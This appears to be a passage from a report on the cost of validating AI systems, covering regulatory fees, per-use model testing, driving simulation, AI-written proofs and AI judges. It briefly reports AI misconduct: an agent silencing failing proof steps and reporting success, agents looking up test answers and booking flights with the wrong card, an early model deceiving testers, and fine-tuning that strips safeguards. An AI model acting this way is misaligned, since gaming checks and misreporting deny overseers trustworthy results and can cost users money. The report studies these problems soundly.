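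FDA fees partly indicate how much cheaper a change is than a new approval. The table shows standard fees for the year from October 2026, mostly from RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The 510(k) figure is an estimate based on that fee's 4.5% share in the previous year's list, the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, assuming the share did not change.

| Application | Fee | Share of a full application |
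|---|---|---|
| Full application for a new high-risk device | $636,732 | 100% |
| Panel-track supplement, for a major change that needs substantial clinical data | $509,386 | 80% |
| De Novo request, for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device | $191,020 | 30% |
| 180-day supplement, for a significant change to an approved high-risk device | $95,510 | 15% |
| 510(k), for a device substantially equivalent to one already on sale | About $28,650 | 4.5% |

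A manufacturer whose plan replaced five 180-day supplements would save about $478,000 in fees, minus the cost of preparing the plan. But most AI devices reach the market through the much cheaper 510(k) route, where fee savings would be small and avoiding delay would matter more.

Like EASA's flat fees for aircraft, these fees are weak evidence of whether reviewers get quicker with experience, because Congress sets each one as a fixed percentage of the full fee. They also exclude what the manufacturer spends on its own studies and what hospitals spend on local validation.

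### Testing a general-purpose model once or for every use

Developers of general-purpose models publish many of their safety test results in documents called system cards. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Others check whether the model refuses harmful requests. A developer can run these tests once per model and every customer can benefit, so their cost is mostly shared.

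Other tests make sense only after someone has chosen a use. A law firm needs to know whether the model invents precedents when it searches the firm's files. A hospital needs to know whether a summary of a patient's notes leaves out an allergy, and a shop whose AI agent can issue refunds needs to know whether customers can trick it. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) argues that evaluating general-purpose models only in general terms ignores how much clinical needs, data and the definition of benefit vary between settings.

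Customers can also invalidate the developer's tests by changing the model. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that they could remove the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The developer's refusal tests would not have applied to the customised model. Giving a model new tools can also make earlier tests inapplicable, because a mistake that is harmless in a chat window may trigger a real payment.

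The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, provides some of the few published costs for testing agents. In 2025, they tested nine models on nine sets of tasks, including coding, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per run and $4,400 per model. In most of their comparisons, letting a model reason for longer made it less accurate, so a customer who changes even this setting may need new tests. They also found agents looking up the test answers online and booking flights with the wrong credit card, which a simple accuracy score could miss.

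Their project measured ability more than safety, and demonstrating a low failure rate would take many more runs for each use. By the rule of three, which divides three by the failure rate, a company would need 3,000 runs without a serious failure to be 95% confident that its agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. At $1.84 each, the runs would cost about $5,500. If a person spent five minutes checking each one, the checking would take 250 hours and cost $25,000 at $100 an hour. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would multiply both costs by ten. Human checking, which the $40,000 mostly leaves out, could be the larger expense.

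### When the model changes

A new version of a model can behave differently even on tasks its developer did not mean to change. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-4's score on a test of recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2% in three months. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The old version had nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the new one nearly always answered that it wasn't. Since neither version could really do the task, the fall in score is weak evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable. But a product that depended on the old answers would still have stopped working.

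Safety results can go out of date just as quickly. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that an outside tester, Apollo Research, had advised against releasing an early version because it deceived people so often in tests. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. Apollo's results were a useful warning, but they could not show how that version would behave, so Anthropic needed further tests.

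Developers cannot yet avoid fresh validation by proving that a new version is safe. The National Academies concluded that existing verification methods cannot scale enough to give meaningful safety guarantees for models of this kind.

Some developers have rules for reusing old results. Under Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, a model needed a full assessment if it was notably more capable than the last model to receive one, or if six months' worth of improvements had accumulated. Claude Opus 4.1, released three months after Opus 4, met neither condition, and Anthropic published a short addendum to the earlier system card. The policy resembles aviation's rules for derivative aircraft, which also account for many small changes adding up.

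Customers' costs can grow faster than developers' because customers have to test each use. Suppose a company uses one model for 20 tasks, and the developer replaces the model four times a year. The developer has to assess four versions, while the company has to test 80 combinations of version and task. If each test took 75 hours, which is the estimate for a repeat audit at Stanford, the company would need three full-time employees just for testing. It could avoid most of this work by staying with an old version for a year, but only if the developer kept that version available, and the company would miss any safety improvements in newer ones.

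### Evaluation costs per release

The little evidence available suggests that developers now do more safety testing per major release than they did in 2023. OpenAI used more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 for dangers in 2023 and more than 100 for GPT-4o in 2024. For GPT-5 in 2025, it reported more than 400 outside testers, who worked over 9,000 hours, or about four and a half person-years. The number of testers is a weak proxy for cost because one expert may work for a day and another for a month. The later models also had more features to test, such as speech and tool use.

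More capable models also need a different kind of evidence. If a model plainly cannot help anyone make a weapon, a few tests may be enough to show it. Once a developer can no longer rule out such help, it has to show that its safeguards work against people trying to get around them. Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4, and in its September 2026 system card it treats Claude Opus 5.5 as capable enough to need protection against misuse for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

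OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026 that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This is direct evidence that its safety work takes longer, but the company also now requires more of that work. The same set of tests could have become cheaper while the total cost of safety work rose.

Some costs should fall because a developer can reuse test questions, and the software that runs them, on every new model. But this saving does not last indefinitely, because a test stops being informative once nearly every model passes it, and its questions may leak into training data. Experts then have to write harder questions.

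No major developer appears to publish what it spends on evaluating each release, or how its staff hours are divided between running new tests and repeating old ones. Customers publish even less, so a bank could validate its tenth use of a model far more cheaply than its first without anyone outside the bank knowing.

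## Can automation lower the cost of validation?

Checking an AI agent's test results by hand can cost several times as much as running the tests, so how much a company saves depends on which part of the work it automates. Automation has made it much cheaper to test in simulation, prove that software meets its specification, and grade test results. It has done less to help engineers find out what is different about a new domain, so the total cost falls much less than the cost of the tasks where automation saves the most.

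### Testing dangerous moments more often

Most driving is uneventful, so most test miles provide little information about crashes. With importance sampling, testers make rare dangerous situations common, then give each result less weight to correct for their added frequency.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and a driverless car crashes in 1% of those encounters and at no other time. Its true crash rate is one per million trips, so engineers who simulated ordinary traffic would need about 50 million trips to see 50 crashes. If they make a car cut in on half of all trips instead, they will see about 25 crashes in every 5,000 trips, or 50 in 10,000. Cut-ins are now 5,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash:

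50 × (1/5,000) ÷ 10,000 = 1 in a million

The weight of a test result is p/q, where p is the probability of the tested situation in real traffic and q is its probability in the test.

The same results can help in another city. If drivers there cut in three times as often, engineers can triple the weight on cut-ins and estimate three crashes per million trips without running another simulation. As with giving old miles partial credit, someone has to measure how often local drivers cut in, and the car has to handle cut-ins equally well in both places. Reweighting also can't account for crashes in situations that engineers left out of the tests.

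Real traffic involves far too many combinations for engineers to choose the dangerous ones by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to control the cars around the one being tested. These cars usually drive normally, but occasionally one makes a dangerous move with a known probability. The network learned only from moments when a crash was possible, which made up about 0.2% of the time steps in one highway simulation. The table shows how many tests the researchers needed to estimate a car's crash rate to within 30%.

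| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400-metre trips | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the tracks, a real car responded to simulated traffic. The speed-up was smaller, around 940 times, on simulated trips of 25 kilometres, about the length of an American commute.

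Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle test centre, says the method makes testing "much cheaper". That is probably right, but the speed-ups count only the tests, not the work of building a digital copy of each track and training the traffic on it. When the researchers used the same trained traffic to test a second car model, testing was still about 1,000 times faster, so a company can spread this work across all the vehicles it tests on the same roads.

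Feng and colleagues also covered only road layout and moving objects, two of the six groups of conditions in a standard description of driving scenarios. They left out weather and temporary changes to the road, so their tests would not have revealed Waymo's trouble with floods and roadworks.

### Validating the simulator

Traditional simulators depend heavily on what a company's cars have already recorded. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates realistic camera images and laser scans (Waymo, 2026). It is a version of Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive scenes. In one demonstration, the simulation starts from a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way, then continues with generated images. TTNews quotes a Waymo spokeswoman as saying that the model will help the company expand to "more places and new driving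 environments".

A simulator can help with expansion only if its results hold in the new place. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) explains that differences between simulated and real conditions can change the results of individual tests and engineers' judgment of whether they have tested enough. Running more simulations does not correct such an error. In the cut-in example, if real drivers cut in twice as often as the engineers assumed, the estimated crash rate will be half the true rate, however many trips they simulate.

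Some of this checking has to be done locally, because a simulator that matches reality in Phoenix may still misrepresent how falling snow affects a laser scanner or how people drive on ice. Engineers can record drives in the new city, reproduce them in the simulator and compare the car's behaviour. Learned simulators may be especially prone to errors in new conditions. According to *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), they often perform well in conditions like those in their training data but degrade sharply elsewhere. They are most valuable for simulating events that the cars have never encountered, but these simulations are also the hardest to check, because nobody has recordings to compare them with.

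### AI-written proofs

Writing a proof about software used to take so much expert work that few companies attempted it. The first proof of seL4 took 20 person-years. AI suits the task because a proof is hard to find but easy to check. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that a model can keep proposing proofs while a conventional program rejects the wrong ones, so nobody has to trust the model.

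*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) collected 849 proof tasks from eight real software projects, including an operating system and a memory allocator. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of them, at an average cost of $13.65 and 15 minutes per task. For 460 of the tasks, human experts had divided the proof into smaller statements called lemmas. When the researchers removed the lemmas, the model's success rate on those tasks fell only from 92% to 87%, but the average cost was $52. On the hardest project, it proved 41% at $96 per task.

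Later systems have done better. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to prove all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. This took about 380 hours of model time and no expert help, although people had already written the statements to prove. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) cut costs by up to 31% relative to the strongest rival system by reserving expensive reasoning for the difficult steps, but their system proved only 60.5% of the tasks in a benchmark of large software projects. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that even a small model that companies can run on their own computers proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems.

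The best evidence about a whole system comes from Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They used AI agents to prove that xv6, a teaching operating system with a 6,657-line kernel, keeps to a precise description of safe behaviour. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and finished the proof 102 days after the initial idea. Even if both researchers worked on it every day, that is less than one person-year. The comparison with seL4 is rough, because the two proofs cover different properties and the xv6 figure excludes the cost of running the agents.

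The xv6 proof also takes little work to maintain when only the code changes. Each time the researchers changed the code, an agent repaired the proof within several hours, whereas even a small local optimisation to seL4 had taken people two or three days. Changes to the specification were much slower, because one stronger guarantee could affect many files. The agents were also poor at choosing useful abstractions. Several times they worked for days without getting closer to a proof, until the researchers stopped them and defined the goal more precisely.

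### Proofs about the wrong thing

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how agents wrote and verified security software, including the encryption scheme FrodoKEM. Philipp supervised the FrodoKEM work for about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. Allowing for review and preparation, Philipp estimates that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than doing the work by hand, though this is a single comparison. A new domain also often changes what the software has to do, and a proof cannot show that the specification is still right.

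One of FrodoKEM's functions was correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. It passed every proof, and it passed the standard tests for the smallest version. Philipp found the fault only with tests for the larger versions. The fault came from an assumption that held in the first setting but failed in the next, as happened with Ariane 5's software.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a similar problem. Their crash-recovery theorem assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about recovering files a user had saved. An agent had noted this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

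Errors like these are fairly common even in expert-prepared material. *AuXSpec* (2026) reviewed 300 reference problems and confirmed errors in 22. In nine of those, someone had already proved a theorem about a wrong specification. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that AI agents repairing real software did not benefit from writing their own specifications, but that giving them a correct one raised their success rate from 85% to as much as 96%.

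Other tools are designed to catch the errors. In *claimcheck*, Amster and Baker (2026) have one model translate a formal specification back into plain English without seeing the original request, then have another compare the translation with the request. This can reveal that a company has proved less than it meant to, but not that the request itself was wrong for the new domain.

Suppose a company proves that a driverless lorry always leaves enough room to stop, assuming the road's friction is at least 0.5. On snow, friction might be 0.2, and the lorry would need 2.5 times the braking distance. AI could probably produce a new proof for the lower figure quickly. But someone still has to realise that friction matters, measure how low it gets, and check whether the lorry can keep that gap in local traffic.

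Even a proof of the right property covers only part of a working system. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes feeding unusual inputs to a verified compression program. This exposed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof did not cover.

### AI judges

In an automated evaluation, one AI model can write test scenarios, another can play the user, and a third, usually called a judge, can grade the results. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic released in 2025, one model probes another in simulated conversations and a judge scores the transcripts. People still decide what to look for and what to do about the results.

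Automated judges often agree with people when the grading criteria are specific. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, the judge had a written safety criterion for each case and gave the same verdict as human reviewers in 96% of 210 cases. In *DailySafe* (2026), which covers everyday conversations that include images, Claude Opus 5.5 matched people on 90% of safety decisions. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which tested agents in several languages, found that judges disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases for one model and 23% to 41% for another.

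AI judges can't be expected to match human reviewers every time, because the reviewers also disagree with each other. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), human reviewers agreed with each other on 89% of verdicts about whether an agent had acted safely, and a panel of five AI judges agreed with them on 79%. Across all the study's questions, the panel matched the reviewers 77% of the time overall and 98% of the time when all five judges agreed. A company could therefore accept unanimous verdicts and send the rest to people, as long as the judges don't all make the same mistakes.

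When judges are wrong, they tend to be too lenient. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* attributes this to inconsistencies and subtle behaviour that judges miss. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis, people rejected 22 of the 225 answers that the judge passed, but accepted only 9 of the 225 it failed. A judge can also be much less accurate on some tests than it is overall. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports that its judge was right 85% of the time overall but only 68% of the time on one type of safety test.

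Such errors are a serious problem for a company that wants to show that dangerous failures are rare. Suppose a judge passes 30,000 runs in a row. If it catches every failure, the company can be 95% confident that its agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. If it misses half of them, the same result only supports a failure rate below one in 5,000. People could recheck the runs that the judge passed, but they might read thousands before finding a failure. Planting known failures and counting how many the judge catches is much cheaper. If the judge catches all 300 planted failures, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of failures like those. The judge could still miss every failure of a kind that nobody thought to plant.

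A judge therefore has to be checked in each new domain, just as a simulator does. A bank cannot assume that a judge reliable in English will be equally reliable in Thai, and a hospital has to decide which omissions from a patient's summary are dangerous before a judge can check for them.

### What remains after automation

If a company makes a share s of its validation work k times cheaper, the new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

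1 − s + s/k

If the automated work accounts for 60% of the cost of validation and becomes ten times cheaper, a bill of 100 falls to 46. The remaining work still costs 40, which is now 87% of the bill.

| Share of cost automated | Bill if that share becomes 10 times cheaper | Bill if it becomes 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46 | 40.1 |
| 80% | 28 | 20.1 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 5.1 |

If automation makes 60% of the work a thousand times cheaper instead of ten times, it saves only about another 6% of the original cost. Automating 80% of the work instead of 60% saves another 18%, even if the automated work is only ten times cheaper. A 2,000-fold reduction in simulated tests may therefore matter less to a company than a modest reduction in local hazard analysis.

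Savings from a new tool do not count as learning, because the tool would have cut the cost of a company's first city by the same proportion as the cost of its tenth. A tool lowers the minimum cost per city only if it reduces the work that must be done in each city, as Aurora's automated mapping does.

Optimists expect AI to automate much of the remaining work. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated 97% of 1,276 textbook statements into another proof language and proved that the translations were correct. People spent about two days on six especially hard statements, and the company estimated that the whole job would have taken 2.75 person-years without AI. It concluded that verified software engineering can grow without a matching increase in human oversight. *Specula* (2026) argues that AI can also lower the cost of writing specifications. Shuo Feng, who led the work on trained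 traffic, told Tsinghua University that using AI to test AI could be an affordable and timely way to test the safety of cars.

Philipp is more sceptical and concludes that an agent can be trusted only to the extent that it receives strong feedback on its work. When an early check was weak, Philipp's agent silenced the failing proof steps and reported success. Philipp also warns that an agent that writes both a program and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that many limits on AI lie outside the system also supports scepticism, since a better prover cannot give a company local accident data that do not exist yet.

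For now, the sceptics have the stronger case on new domains. Theorem Labs could generate its specifications automatically because each translation had to match an existing original, and a new city has no original to match. But automated proofs can also help people write specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes asked agents to prove a rough specification that they expected to fail, because the failed proof showed them what they had overlooked. People could therefore do a smaller share of the work even if they keep making the final decisions.

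### Qualifying tools and reviewing their results

A company that relies on a tool also has to show that the tool works. In aviation, the DO-330 standard describes how to qualify a tool that replaces or reduces a required check when nobody verifies the tool's output. A code generator that could introduce a fault into the most critical software needs about as much scrutiny as that software, while a testing tool that could only miss a fault needs much less. Later projects can reuse much of this work if they use the same version of the tool in the same way, so the cost of qualifying a tool is largely shared across projects.

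This favours AI that writes proofs, because the company can qualify the conventional proof checker instead of the AI. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) describes a system that works this way. It costs about $0.36 per proof condition on one set of programs and $1.03 on another, excluding a cheaper preparation step. An AI judge has no such checker, and each new version could grade differently, so a company would have to compare each version's verdicts with people's again.

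Regulators' time may be harder to expand than companies' computing power. Suppose an agency can review 20 applications a year, and automation lets companies submit 40 instead of 20. The backlog then grows by 20 applications a year, so the wait for a decision gets a year longer every year, even though each application costs less to prepare. The delay will be smaller if the evidence is easy to review. A reviewer of the xv6 proof has to understand the theorem and its assumptions, but doesn't have to read the proof's 1.6 million lines. A reviewer of evidence from a million simulated trips has to understand the simulator too.

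Regulators could also respond to cheaper tests by demanding more of them. If a test becomes ten times cheaper and the regulator asks for evidence of a failure rate ten times lower, the company needs about ten times as many tests. It then spends as much as before, even though meeting the old standard would cost 90% less, and the public gets stronger evidence of safety. Nobody appears to have measured how regulators actually respond. They would have good reason to stop asking for more simulated tests once errors in the simulator matter more than the number of runs. Reducing those errors would require more real driving in the new city.
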